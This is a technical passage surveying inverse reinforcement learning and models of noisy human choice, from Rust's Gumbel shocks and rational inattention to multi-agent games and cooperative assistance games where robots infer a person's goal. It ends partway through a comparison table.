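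Rust assumed that every action gets a new, independent shock at every step, drawn from a Gumbel distribution. With a scale of 1, the probability that such a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). (Shifting the distribution to make the average shock zero changes no choice.) Let Q(a) be the value of action a before the shock and u = Q(a) + ε(a) its total value. The person chooses a if every other total is lower. The probability density of a total of u for action a is

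exp(Q(a) − u) × exp(−exp(Q(a) − u))

and the probability that all the other totals are below u is the product, over the other actions b, of exp(−exp(Q(b) − u)). Multiplying the two adds up the terms in the exponents. With S = Σ exp Q(b), summed over all actions including a, the result is

exp(Q(a)) × exp(−u) × exp(−S exp(−u))

Integrating the last two factors over every possible u gives 1/S, so the probability of choosing a is exp(Q(a)) / S, which is the logit formula.

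The same calculation gives the soft value. The best total is below u with probability exp(−S exp(−u)), so it also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log S. If the shocks average zero, the best total therefore averages log S, which is log Σ exp Q(b). If the shocks have scale σ instead of 1, the inverse temperature β is 1/σ.

At the raised bridge, the commuter's soft value was equivalent to being about 20 minutes from work, although the fastest route takes 25. Under Rust's assumptions, her trip takes 26.9 minutes on average because she sometimes waits, but she waits only when she feels like it. Following her tastes is worth 6.6 minutes to her, which leaves 20.3. Rawat and Rust give the general result that the entropy term equals the expected value of the rewards that the person observes and the researcher does not.

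The Gumbel distribution is harder to defend. Matějka and McKay cite proofs by McFadden and by John Yellott that independent shocks produce the logit only if they follow a Gumbel distribution. They add that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why tastes should follow this distribution.

### A bonus for acting randomly

Researchers in machine learning usually treat the bonus in the 2010 derivation as something the person wants in addition to her reward. In each state it is worth (1/β) H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of her action probabilities there. If β is very large, the bonus vanishes and she acts perfectly, and as β approaches zero, she chooses uniformly at random. The bonus is useful in training machines because it keeps a learning algorithm trying every action, but it is less convincing as an account of people. Rawat and Rust object that it isn't clear why anyone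 should care about the entropy of their own policy, when people would normally care about a policy only for the rewards it brings.

They object only to the bonus as a description of psychology. The formula still holds, because hidden tastes lead to the same probabilities. But it matters which account is true if a machine is going to act for the person. Suppose a self-driving car always turns off at a raised bridge. If the commuter's waiting was a mistake, the car saves her 1.9 minutes on average each time the bridge is up. If she waited because she felt like it, the car takes away a choice that was worth 6.6 minutes to her, leaving her worse off by the equivalent of 4.7 minutes after counting the time saved. Both accounts give the same probability for every action, so the observer cannot use any record of her behaviour on these roads to tell which is right.

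### Costly attention

Matějka and McKay derived the logit from a third source of randomness, the difficulty of finding things out. In their model, the person starts with beliefs about the payoffs v_i of her options but does not know them. She can investigate in any way she likes before choosing, but each unit by which she reduces her uncertainty, measured as entropy, lowers her payoff by λ. If she investigates by asking yes-or-no questions, this loss is proportional to the number of questions she expects to ask.

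An optimal investigator learns only what could change her choice. Let P⁰_i be how often she picks option i overall, averaged over everything the payoffs might be. When the payoffs are v, her choice probabilities P_i maximise

Σ P_i v_i − λ Σ P_i log(P_i / P⁰_i)

The second term is the price of making her choice depend on the facts. Setting the derivative to zero, as in the derivation of the 2010 model, gives

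P_i ∝ P⁰_i exp(v_i / λ)

If all the options look alike to her before she investigates, the P⁰_i are equal and cancel, leaving the logit with β = 1/λ. The randomness in her choices consists of errors that were not worth the effort of avoiding, so a machine that already knows the payoffs could help her by choosing for her.

When the options do not look alike, the P⁰_i stay in the formula and can dominate it. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveller chooses between a train with a certain payoff of ½ and two buses, each equally likely to be fast, with a payoff of 1, or slow, with a payoff of 0. All three options have the same average payoff. But if she knows that exactly one of the buses is fast, she puts all her effort into finding out which, and never takes the train. An observer who left out the P⁰_i would have to conclude that she strongly dislikes trains.

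This result covers a single choice. Rawat and Rust point out that a model of a sequence of choices would have to track the person's beliefs, which change as she learns. *Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) gives a way to do so. Its decision-maker can acquire information about a changing world before she acts in each period. She then behaves as in Rust's model, except that each action's payoff has an extra term, called a predisposition. This term favours the actions she is likely to take on average, given what she knows at that moment, and it depends on her past actions but not directly on the state of the world. If the world changes slowly, she tends to repeat her actions because checking for changes takes effort, and so she behaves as if switching actions lowered her payoff.

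The standard model, once fitted to such a person, predicts her behaviour correctly as long as she faces the same problem. In a new problem her predispositions change, and the predictions fail because the model treats those predispositions as fixed preferences. The idea that attention takes effort therefore supports using the model for imitation in a familiar setting, but gives less reason to trust the inferred reward elsewhere.

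Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's theory of information-theoretic bounded rationality is closely related. In their theory a person starts from a default way of acting and pays for every departure from it, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what she does and the default. Steiner and colleagues show that their own problem can be rewritten in this form, with the default itself chosen optimally. If the default is to pick uniformly among N actions, the cost of a policy π is

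(1/β) (log N − H(π))

This is the entropy bonus with its sign reversed, plus a constant. If every state offers the same number of actions, the constant never affects a choice and the person behaves exactly as in the maximum causal entropy model. Otherwise, the two theories make different predictions.

### Two doors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) list the three behavioural models that the field uses most: perfect choice, the maximum causal entropy model and the Boltzmann-rational model. A Boltzmann-rational person takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the action's value if she acts perfectly from then on, so she doesn't account for her own future mistakes. This model is the same as the maximum causal entropy model for single choices, but can be very different for sequences of choices.

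Suppose a person must choose between two doors. Door A leads to a room with one exit, worth 1. Door B leads to a room with five exits, each worth 0. There is no discounting and β = 1.

For the Boltzmann-rational person, each door is worth as much as the best exit behind it, so door A is worth 1 and door B is worth 0. She takes A with probability e / (e + 1), or 73 percent. In the maximum causal entropy model, door A is still worth 1, but door B is worth ln(5 × exp 0) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, because she will choose at random among its five exits and that randomness adds to the door's value. She takes A with probability e / (e + 5), or only 35 percent, even though it leads to the only exit with any value.

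An observer who assumes the wrong model misjudges the reward. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational and takes A 73 percent of the time, while the observer uses the maximum causal entropy model and knows that the other exits are worth 0. The observer solves exp(r) / (exp(r) + 5) = 0.73 and infers a reward of r = 1 + ln 5 = 2.61 for A. The opposite mistake is worse. If the person follows the maximum causal entropy model and the observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, the observer sees her take A 35 percent of the time and infers a reward of 1 − ln 5 = −0.61, which makes the best exit look like the worst.

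The gap between the two models shrinks as choices become more reliable, because the five exits add ln 5 / β, which falls as β rises. At β = 3 the models give A probabilities of 95 and 80 percent. At β = 10 an observer who picks the wrong model is off by only 0.16 in reward. The choice between the models therefore matters most for people whose behaviour is noisy, and noisy behaviour is the reason for using either model.

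Which person is more believable depends on where the exits lead. If they lead to five restaurants and her appetite changes from day to day, a room with five exits is better than a room with one, as it is in Rust's model. But if all five open onto the same pavement, the extra doors are worth nothing. With a uniform default, Ortega and Braun's theory agrees with the Boltzmann-rational model here. It subtracts log N from the value of a room with N exits, which replaces the sum of exponentials with their average, so door B is worth log(exp 0) = 0 and she takes A 73 percent of the time.

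In *Dynamic Logit With Choice Aversion* (2015), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Tomasz Strzalecki place Rust's model with discounting at one end of a family of models. In Rust's model, the person always prefers a menu with more items, however poor the additions. In other models in the family, the person is averse to choice and would remove an item whose value falls below some threshold.

An earlier draft, Fudenberg and Strzalecki's *Recursive Stochastic Choice* (2012), compares discounted logit with an "error-averse" rule that penalises the addition of undesirable options. Suppose a room has one exit worth 1 and somebody adds another worth 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational person still values the room at 1, because she expects to choose perfectly. For the maximum causal entropy person, its value rises to log(e + 1) = 1.31. A person who knows she will take the bad exit 27 percent of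 the time, and gets no benefit from doing so, would value the room at 0.73. All three choose between the exits in the same way once inside, so an observer can tell them apart only by watching them choose between rooms.

### Independent errors that get rarer as they get costlier

However one interprets the randomness, the formula restricts the errors a person can make. One restriction is that errors are independent over time. Given the state, what the commuter did at the last raised bridge does not help predict what she will do at the next one. In Rust's version, this follows from drawing new taste shocks at every step.

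Real tastes last longer than the model assumes. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) studies people whose utilities may be correlated over time. Their later choices can appear to depend on earlier ones, because the earlier choices reveal tastes they still have. Errors can also persist, as researchers have measured in the cooking game Overcooked.

Treating a lasting taste as a series of independent errors makes an observer overconfident. Suppose the commuter has a weight of −0.1 per minute and dislikes sitting at the bridge all season. She turns off on all ten mornings. If her errors were independent, the probability of this would be 0.62 to the tenth power, or just under 1 percent, so the observer concludes that she cares about minutes far more than −0.1 implies. But she made up her mind only once, so the ten mornings contain about as much evidence as one.

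Independent shocks can also distort decisions about timing. *Dynamic Random Utility* includes a proof that a widely used specification of taste shocks can give the option to wait a negative value and bias the estimates. A small example shows how new shocks at each decision might do this. Someone has to book one of two equally good restaurants for Friday, either today or tomorrow. Waiting has no penalty and keeps both options open. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the value of each booking is 0 and the value of waiting is 0.9 × ln 2 = 0.62. The model predicts that she waits 48 percent of the time and books today 52 percent of the time. It ties her hidden tastes to the act of choosing, so she enjoys them a day sooner if she chooses today. An economist who saw people wait more often than this would have to invent some other reason for it.

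The formula also makes large errors rare. The log odds of taking the better of two actions equal β times the difference in their values. At β = 1, a person picks the worse action 27 percent of the time when the values differ by 1, 5 percent when they differ by 3, and 0.7 percent when they differ by 5. Only the difference matters, so saving five minutes affects the choice of route as much on a ten-hour drive as on a ten-minute one.

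Costly attention gives a reason to expect this pattern. In Matějka and McKay's model, doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving the cost of information, because the person looks more carefully when more is at stake. They note that if her capacity for attention were fixed instead, she could not look more carefully when the stakes rose, and one would expect her error rate to stay the same.

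Habits, false beliefs and lack of skill can all produce errors that are frequent and serious. The model cannot represent such errors, so it has to explain a frequent action by a high value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* identifies this as a general weakness of fitting rewards by maximum likelihood, which tends to give high rewards to whatever people often do, whether or not it benefits them. Its method drops the formula for errors and assumes only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible total reward. It then keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. This avoids a false theory of mistakes, but somebody has to supply the limits, and the result is a set of rewards rather than a single one. The paper proves that the baseline with a separate β for each person can leave a fixed error in cases where the set of remaining rewards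 converges to the right ones.

### Beliefs, patience and risk

The soft value of an action averages over what might happen next, using the true transition probabilities. The model therefore assumes that the person knows these probabilities. If she doesn't, the reward function inferred from her behaviour can represent her mistaken beliefs as preferences.

Suppose the commuter believes that the bridge is down on 80 percent of mornings, when it is really down on half. With her usual weight of −0.1 per minute, the river road seems worth −2.21 to her instead of −2.51, and she takes it on 69 percent of mornings instead of 62. An observer who knows the true odds and looks only at which road she takes would need a weight of about −0.27 to explain this, and would conclude that she is almost three times as impatient as she is. Her choices at the raised bridge, where no uncertainty is left, would still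 fit −0.1, so a careful observer might notice the conflict, but not every problem includes a decision that exposes the false belief.

Discounting is another source of error. With a constant γ, a delay of one day reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion whether the delay comes this week or next year. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In a common version, a reward t days away counts for 1 / (1 + kt) of its full value.

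With k = 1, someone offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow takes the 10, because 15 tomorrow is worth only 7.5 to her. If both rewards are delayed by ten days, she prefers the 15, which is worth 1.25 to her, against 0.91 for the 10. When the tenth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the 10. A person with a constant γ never reverses a preference this way, because delaying both rewards by ten days multiplies both values by γ^10. An observer who assumes a constant γ has to attribute the reversal to noise or to a change in what she wants.

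The model is also neutral about risk once the payoffs are in units of reward. In the earlier choice between a safe 1 and a gamble on 3 or −3, only the gamble's average of 0 mattered. Skalse and Abate point to evidence, going back to Maurice Allais in 1953, that people often respond to the risk itself. Researchers have built inverse methods with more realistic assumptions about both discounting and risk. Others have given simulated people such biases to see what the standard methods infer. Skalse and Abate have also proved theorems about the effect of a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

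### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom mishandles options that are nearly the same. In the usual example, a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half of the time. The company then adds a blue bus that differs from the red one only in colour. Under the axiom, the odds between the train and the red bus must stay even, and since the traveller doesn't care about colour, she is equally likely to take either bus. Each option therefore gets one third, so the train's share falls from one half to one third. It would be more natural for the train to keep its half and the buses to share the rest.

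Rust's model has the same fault, because it gives each bus an independent taste shock, although someone who feels like taking a bus would be happy with either. The maximum causal entropy model extends the problem to whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the path formula that it gave each of the three routes from A to B a probability of one third. But if the two routes that share their first stretch differ only in which side of a car park they pass, they are practically the same option, like the red and blue buses, and the formula still gives them two thirds of the probability between them.

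Models in which attention takes effort avoid this objection. Matějka and McKay proved that a person in such a model who knows in advance that two options have the same payoff treats them as one, so a duplicate leaves the probability of every other option unchanged. However, her choices no longer follow an ordinary logit model. Adding an option can even make her more likely to choose an existing one, because the new option gives her a reason to investigate. No model with hidden tastes of Rust's kind can reproduce this effect.

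Robots that learn from people face the problem in an acute form, because a person moving a robot arm can choose among endlessly many paths that differ by a hair. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction. They call the rule that they criticise the Boltzmann model, but it gives whole paths a probability proportional to their exponentiated reward, so where actions have certain outcomes it is the maximum causal entropy model. Their replacement, LESS, divides the weight of each path by the number of paths like it:

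P(path) ∝ exp(r(path)) / Σ similarity(path, other path)

The sum runs over all paths, including the path itself. Similarity is highest when two paths have identical features and falls as their features differ more, at a rate the method estimates from a sample of paths. Three identical paths each get a third of their former weight and together count as one. For the buses, LESS predicts a half, a quarter and a quarter. For the two doors, it gives 73 percent if the five exits are identical and 35 percent if they have nothing in common. The similarity of the exits seems a better reason for choosing between those answers than their number alone.

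Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 people recruited online, excluding three for inattention. Each participant saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path to the goal. One group could go left or right by equally long paths, and 47.5 percent of them went left. A third, longer path ran through the obstacle to catch people who had not read the instructions. The other group had the same options plus two more paths on the right, of the same length as the original right-hand path. The share going left should fall to 23 percent if the similar paths count as separate options, but stay at 47.5 percent if they count as one. In this group, 41 percent went left.

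The observed share differs from 23 percent by a statistically significant amount, but not from 47.5 percent. With only 37 people in the second group, the true share could be from about 25 to 57 percent. The experiment is therefore evidence against treating similar paths as separate options, but it doesn't show that people group them completely. Neither rule explained why participants preferred one of the three paths on the right to the other two. LESS is also not the only possible explanation for the result. Someone who first picks a side, judging each by its best path, would go left just as often, and a Boltzmann-rational person would behave this way if left and right were her first two actions.

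The correction changes how much an observer learns from each demonstration. The uncorrected rule gives a path with many near-copies a low probability even if the path is excellent, so the observer learns too little from it and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each rule, Bobu and colleagues recovered the reward better when they assumed the rule that had generated the data, whichever it was. LESS therefore improves inference only if people do group similar paths.

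They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee, keeping it close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own bodies. Such an arm can take too many paths to list, so the observer compares each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and a different sample may lead to a different conclusion. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two rules were equally consistent with 300 or 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend, but in the body task the rules differed only at 1,000.

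When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations for a task, the uncorrected rule became the more consistent one. They suggest that a few demonstrations with unusual paths dominate its result, so the result changes little from sample to sample as long as those few agree. Nobody had an independent record of what the 12 people wanted, so we don't know whether the more consistent result was also more accurate.

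## Modelling several agents, and inferring a partner's goal

### Taking turns

So far the drawbridge has been up or down at random. Suppose instead that a keeper with his own goals, such as letting boats through, decides each morning whether to raise it. Ziebart and colleagues extended their 2010 model to games like this, in which players take turns and see what the others have done. Each player has a separate reward, again a weighted sum of features, and knows the others' rewards and policies.

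An observer who already knows the keeper's policy can include the keeper's probabilities in the dynamics and compute the commuter's policy with the usual recursion. This works because, to the commuter, a keeper who raises the bridge on half of all mornings is no different from a bridge that is up half the time.

Usually, though, the observer has to learn both players' policies from the same record. The feature averages then depend on products of the two players' unknown action probabilities, so the problem is not convex. Treating the probability of a whole sequence of actions as one unknown, as in the single-agent proof, makes the problem convex again. But the model then uses a single set of weights for both players, which amounts to assuming that they want the same things.

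Ziebart and colleagues therefore fitted one player at a time. Their algorithm starts from a guess about everyone, refits the commuter while holding the keeper fixed, then refits the keeper, and repeats. A wrong guess about one player can make the other's record impossible to match. If the keeper is estimated to raise the bridge on 10 percent of mornings, no policy can have the commuter waiting at it on 20 percent. So instead of the recorded averages, the algorithm matches the averages that her recorded choices would produce if the keeper behaved as estimated. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that this procedure may not find the best solution, and tried it on a simulated game of pursuit and evasion.

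### Forecasting play when the rewards are known

Another approach starts from the correlated equilibrium, a concept from game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, a signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each player, and no player expects to gain by disobeying. Most games have many such equilibria, so a forecaster needs a reason to pick one. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2011), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games*, pick the one with the highest causal entropy.

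The game of Chicken illustrates the idea. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can stay on course or swerve. If both stay, they crash and get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both swerve, each gets 3. One equilibrium recommends the three outcomes without a crash equally often, which gives each driver 2.67 on average. The maximum entropy equilibrium recommends all four outcomes equally often, so the drivers crash a quarter of the time and average only 2. It is still an equilibrium because a driver told to stay expects 2 from either staying or swerving.

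Nobody would choose this equilibrium as a way to drive, but it makes a safe forecast. Its logarithmic penalty is 2 bits whatever the drivers do, while a forecaster who rules out a crash faces an infinite penalty if one happens. More generally, the maximum causal entropy equilibrium has the smallest worst-case penalty when all the forecaster knows is that the players are in some correlated equilibrium. In a game with many steps it has the form

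P(joint action | s) ∝ exp( expected later entropy − Σ λ × expected gain from switching )

The sum covers every player and every switch that player could make, and each λ is zero or positive. A joint action is therefore less likely if some player would gain a lot by switching.

Ziebart and colleagues computed this equilibrium and six others in 100 random games with four players, and used each to predict the rest. With two actions per player there are 16 joint actions, so a uniform guess has a penalty of 4 bits. The maximum causal entropy equilibrium averaged 3.48 bits. The other six averaged between 4.18 and 5.93, even though the researchers left out cases that a forecast had given zero probability. Assuming the wrong equilibrium can thus produce worse predictions than guessing uniformly. But the test used only play that was in equilibrium by construction, and no human players.

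Equilibria were one of the two main applications in Ziebart and colleagues' 2013 journal article. Their work on equilibria takes the players' rewards as an input and predicts behaviour without inferring what the players want.

### Inferring rewards from equilibrium play

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) addresses the inverse problem for games in which all players act once, at the same time. An observer records many rounds of play and knows the features of each outcome, but not the weights the players put on those features. A player's best action depends on what the others do, so the paper replaces optimality with regret, the most a player could gain on average by following a rule such as "whenever you would take the motorway, take the river road".

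Since the weights are unknown, the method requires the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the recorded behaviour under any possible set of weights. This requirement reduces to a finite list of conditions, even though there are infinitely many possible sets of weights. Each switching rule changes the average features by some amount, perhaps saving two minutes but using more fuel. The requirement is met exactly when each change in the predicted behaviour is a weighted average of the changes in the recorded behaviour. This is sufficient because an average can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so no switch can gain more in the prediction than the best switch gains in the record, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng's feature matching had a similar purpose, since it guaranteed equal reward whatever the weights.

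Many predictions satisfy these conditions, and Waugh and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. The probability of an outcome then falls exponentially with its regret, and the multipliers from the calculation give an estimate of the players' weights.

The method was tested on seven simulated drivers, each choosing among four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The drivers cared mainly about time and slightly about fuel. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred did better only after about 10,000 observations. With few observations, the method also beat the older path formula fitted to each driver separately, which ignores how the drivers affect one another.

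Estimated weights can be used to predict behaviour after the game changes, but counts of past outcomes can't. When the researchers added a new highway, the method's penalty was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a simpler model that made probabilities depend on the outcome's rewards. The true behaviour had a penalty of about 2.7 and a uniform guess about 6.8. The method also did better with an extra driver, a fuel shortage or roadworks. These forecasts assume that weights under which the drivers have little regret in the old game also leave them little regret in the new one. The simulated drivers satisfied this assumption because they were always near an equilibrium.

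### Large populations

Modelling how each of thousands of drivers responds to every other is impractical. A mean-field game replaces the other drivers with a distribution, μ, which gives the share of the population in each state. The travel time on the river road depends on μ, but one more car doesn't noticeably change it. In equilibrium, the policy is the best one given μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy.

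Anahtarci and colleagues estimate μ from the recorded behaviour and hold it fixed, which leaves a single-agent problem with the added condition that the policy must reproduce μ. They considered fitting μ and the policy together, but found that the result might not be an equilibrium, because the fitted policy need not be a best response to the fitted μ.

This version makes a stronger assumption about people than the 2010 model does. It assumes that the recorded behaviour is an exact equilibrium, so everyone acts optimally and any randomness is between equally good actions. The fitted policy matches the recorded features, so it earns the same reward and is also optimal. This differs from earlier work in which every member of the population already chooses with an entropy bonus. That earlier assumption allows for mistakes, so it is closer to the model of imperfect people in the rest of this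 literature.

Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, replaced discounted reward with average reward over an unlimited future, which suits a routine that people repeat indefinitely. The usual recursion for computing soft values relies on the discount factor γ to shrink the remaining error on each pass, so it no longer works. They restore the shrinkage by subtracting a part of the transition probabilities that is the same for every state and action. If that shared part totals 0.1, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.9 and act like a discount factor of 0.9.

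They also allow rewards that are not a weighted sum of a short list of features. In two simulations, one of malware spread and one of consumer choice, the fitted policies closely matched the original ones. In their analysis, they assume that μ and the long-run feature averages are known exactly.

### Guessing a partner's goal

All of these methods analyse a record after the fact. An assistant has to act while its partner is still in the middle of the task, and it often needs only to tell a few possible goals apart. For this it can use the behavioural model as a likelihood in Bayes' rule:

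P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(goal) × Π π(a_t | s_t, goal)

The probability of an action given a goal is π(a | s, goal) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where Q and V are the soft values computed for that goal. Each observed action changes the log odds between two goals by β times the difference between their values of Q(s, a) − V(s). Robots that share control with a person use updates of this kind to infer that person's goal.

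Suppose the commuter is going either to the office or to the gym, and her car gives the two goals even odds. At the next junction, turning left is worth 1 more than turning right if she is going to the office, and 1 less if she is going to the gym. She turns left. Q − V for that turn is 1 higher under the office goal than under the gym goal, so the odds in favour of the office become e^β to 1. The car then gives the office a probability of 73 percent if β = 1, and 99.3 percent if β = 5.

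If her true β is 1, she turns the wrong way 27 percent of the time. A car that assumes β = 5 and infers her goal from a single turn expects to be wrong once in 150 times, but is actually wrong about once in four. In this example the more likely goal is the same for any β, since it depends only on whether she has made more left turns or more right turns. A wrong β does harm when the car acts on its confidence. Suppose the car books a parking space once it is 95 percent sure, and every junction offers the same choice. If it assumes β = 1, it waits until turns in one direction lead by three, which takes about six junctions on average, and it books the wrong place 5 percent of the time. If it assumes β = 5, it books after the first turn and is wrong 27 percent of the time. If it underestimates β as 0.2, it needs a lead of 15, which takes about 32 junctions on average, and the trip may be over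 by then.

When the whole reward function is unknown, a wrong β can affect the inferred reward as well as the confidence in it, and researchers have proved how it does so even when data is unlimited.

### Games in which only one player knows the reward

In this example, the commuter pays no attention to the car that is watching her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formalism in which both act and each takes the other into account. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R the robot's. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each θ, and both see the state and each other's actions. Because the reward is shared, a robot that learns that its owner wants coffee will make coffee for her rather than want coffee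 itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its probabilities for θ, without remembering the history. They also showed that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best policy if the person acts as though the robot did not exist. But if the robot follows that policy, the person may do better by taking the robot into account.

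In one example, a person makes paperclips and staples, and then a robot does the same. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person can make two items, and the robot can make either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. At first, the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49. If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below one half, with a mean of one quarter, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth only 1, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 from her own output and gains 4.1 from the robot's. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, whereas a person acting alone would do so only at exactly one half. Under a model of noisy choice, making one of each would look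 like a small error, but she does it deliberately because of what the robot will infer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learns to navigate a grid from a demonstration, using the 2008 maximum entropy method. An ordinary expert goes straight to the place with the highest reward and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the rest of the grid. Their simulated teacher chooses a path τ that maximises

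θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) lists the feature totals of the path, φ_θ is what the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ, and η sets how much the teacher cares about being understood. The resulting paths visited several areas of high reward. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after these demonstrations than after the expert's.

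The robot's β also affected how well it learned, and an intermediate value worked best. Near β = 0, the robot treats the teacher's choice of path as random and learns nothing. At a very high β, it expects only the best path, and since many rewards share the same best path, the teacher cannot show which reward is hers. At a moderate β, the expected feature totals vary with the reward, so the teacher has distinct totals to match. The β that makes a robot easiest to teach may therefore differ from the one that best describes how often the person errs.

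### A partner who plans around the robot

The robot can treat a person as part of its environment, like the bridge keeper with a known policy, if her choices depend only on the state and her goal. A person who is teaching the robot has no such fixed policy, because her best action depends on what the robot will do next. Changing the robot's plan therefore changes her behaviour, which may in turn change the robot's best plan.

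The 2016 paper dealt with this by searching over the person's rules as well as the robot's actions, where a rule assigns an action to every goal she might have. With four actions and four goals there are already 4⁴ = 256 rules to consider at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this search. A calculation that works backwards has already fixed how the robot will respond later to each of the person's actions. Because she knows her own goal, the value of each of her actions follows directly:

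Q_H(s, a_H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_next(s′)

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ π_H(a_H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a_H)

The state s here includes her goal, and V_next is the value of the plan the robot follows after seeing a_H. If she always takes the action with the highest Q_H, the result is the optimal solution of the game. But π_H can be any rule that depends on these values, such as choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(β Q_H), so the method also allows for imperfect people.

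That noisy version differs from both the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models because its values account for the person's future mistakes but include no bonus for randomness. It resembles the person who valued a room with one good exit and one bad exit at 0.73.

The new update made larger games solvable. For a cooking game with three possible recipes, the standard update took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard update ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. Later algorithms, including AssistanceZero, can handle far larger assistance games.

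In the cooking game, a person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two breads) or tomato soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. If she acted as though she were alone, she might add bread for either dish, and the robot would learn little about which one she wanted. In the optimal solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she wants a sandwich. With this solution, the pair always made the right dish, while a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

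Malik and colleagues then varied both the simulated person and the robot's model of her. When she taught, the pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average, even if her choices were noisy. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was otherwise perfect and about 40 percent if she was noisy. Success depended heavily on whether the person taught, which a robot's designer does not control. Malik and colleagues took some encouragement from a very preliminary pilot study that real people do teach.

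### When to expect teaching

A robot's designer has to decide how it should read people without knowing whether they will teach. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* calls a person literal if she acts without trying to inform the robot, and pedagogic if she chooses informative actions for a robot that takes her literally. A literal robot assumes a literal person, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared reward, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst:

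1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof uses only the definitions. Each step down the list replaces one player who was the best response to the other, so the total can only fall or stay the same. A robot that wrongly expects teaching does worst, which is an argument for building literal robots when it is unclear whether the person will teach.

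Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue for the opposing view with an example in which a literal robot leaves the person powerless. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of four blocks, and have already stacked two. They can finish the wide shape by adding two blocks at the side, or the tall shape by adding one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1.

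Let b be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. If the person makes no mistakes and acts as if alone, she always places a block at the side for the wide shape, and does so half the time for the tall one. After seeing a block at the side, a literal robot's probability for the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

At b = 0.2 this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts hers on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Either way, she cannot get the wide shape. Raising β helped at the junction but doesn't help here, because a block at the side is a good move for both goals. Even a perfectly reliable person is only twice as likely to make that move when she wants the wide shape as when she wants the tall one.

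We can solve this by supposing that she anticipates the literal robot's response, and that this imagined robot sometimes slips, choosing with β = 1. If she wants the wide shape, a block at the side is worth 0.68 to her on average and a block on top is worth −0.24. If she wants the tall shape, the values are 1.32 and 1.76. She therefore puts the block at the side when she wants the wide shape and on top when she wants the tall one, and a robot that expects this can infer her goal from one move. The argument depends on the slips, because if the imagined robot never slipped, someone who wanted the tall shape would get it either way and would have no reason to prefer the top.

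Certainty is possible only if the person always picks the better action. If she instead chooses according to these values with β = 5, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 20 to 71 percent, which is still well above the literal robot's 33 percent limit.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the total the pair can earn. The calculation is then about as fast as planning with a known goal. These conditions are demanding. The first requires at least as many actions as goals, and the paperclip game fails the second because signalling near-indifference slightly reduces the total.

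Their example can also be used to compare the two arguments. Suppose 20 percent of people want the wide shape, and nobody makes mistakes. The pair then completes the right shape this often:

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
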